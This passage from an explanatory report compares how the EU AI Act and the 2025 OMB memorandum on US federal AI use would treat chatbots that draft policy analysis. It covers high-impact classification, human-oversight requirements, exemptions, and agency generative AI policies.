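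Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on the list can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it is unlikely to do serious harm, for instance because it has no material effect on what people decide. Without a record like Alex's, it is hard to know how much a draft influenced a decision. Even if a chatbot were high-risk, Article 14 would not require an official to vary her prompts or write down what she rejected.

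### The rules for US federal agencies

American rules depend more on how an agency uses a system's output than on how the provider describes the system. The memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets them out. Vought issued it in April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, but *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

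The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to public services, or health and safety. A system is still high-impact if a person approves the decision. Agencies must test such a system before using it, have someone who wasn't involved in developing it review an assessment of its impact, and monitor it afterwards. They must also train its operators periodically on that system and ensure suitable human oversight. Agencies had a year to document these practices. They must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers and exempt small pilots.

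The memorandum recognises that risks can arise when AI "merely informs" a decision, including when the people involved don't know how far it influenced them, though it doesn't name automation bias. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices, and the memorandum doesn't apply to AI used as part of a national security system. Its definition of AI also excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so it wouldn't cover a fixed averaging formula like Robodebt's.

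A chatbot that drafts a policy brief would usually fall outside the high-impact rules too, because the brief is normally one of several things a senior official considers. If a department cut people's access to a housing programme mainly because of a chatbot's analysis, the rules could apply. To decide whether the analysis was a principal basis for the cut, someone would again need to know what the chatbot had contributed.

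However, Vought also directed every agency to develop a policy on generative AI, with adequate safeguards and oversight, by the end of 2025. The memorandum leaves the details to each agency, and the policy can cover ordinary drafting. An agency could therefore make the main parts of AlgorithmWatch's method compulsory for its staff by requiring a named owner, a list of options written before anyone opens the chatbot, and a checked record of what changed.
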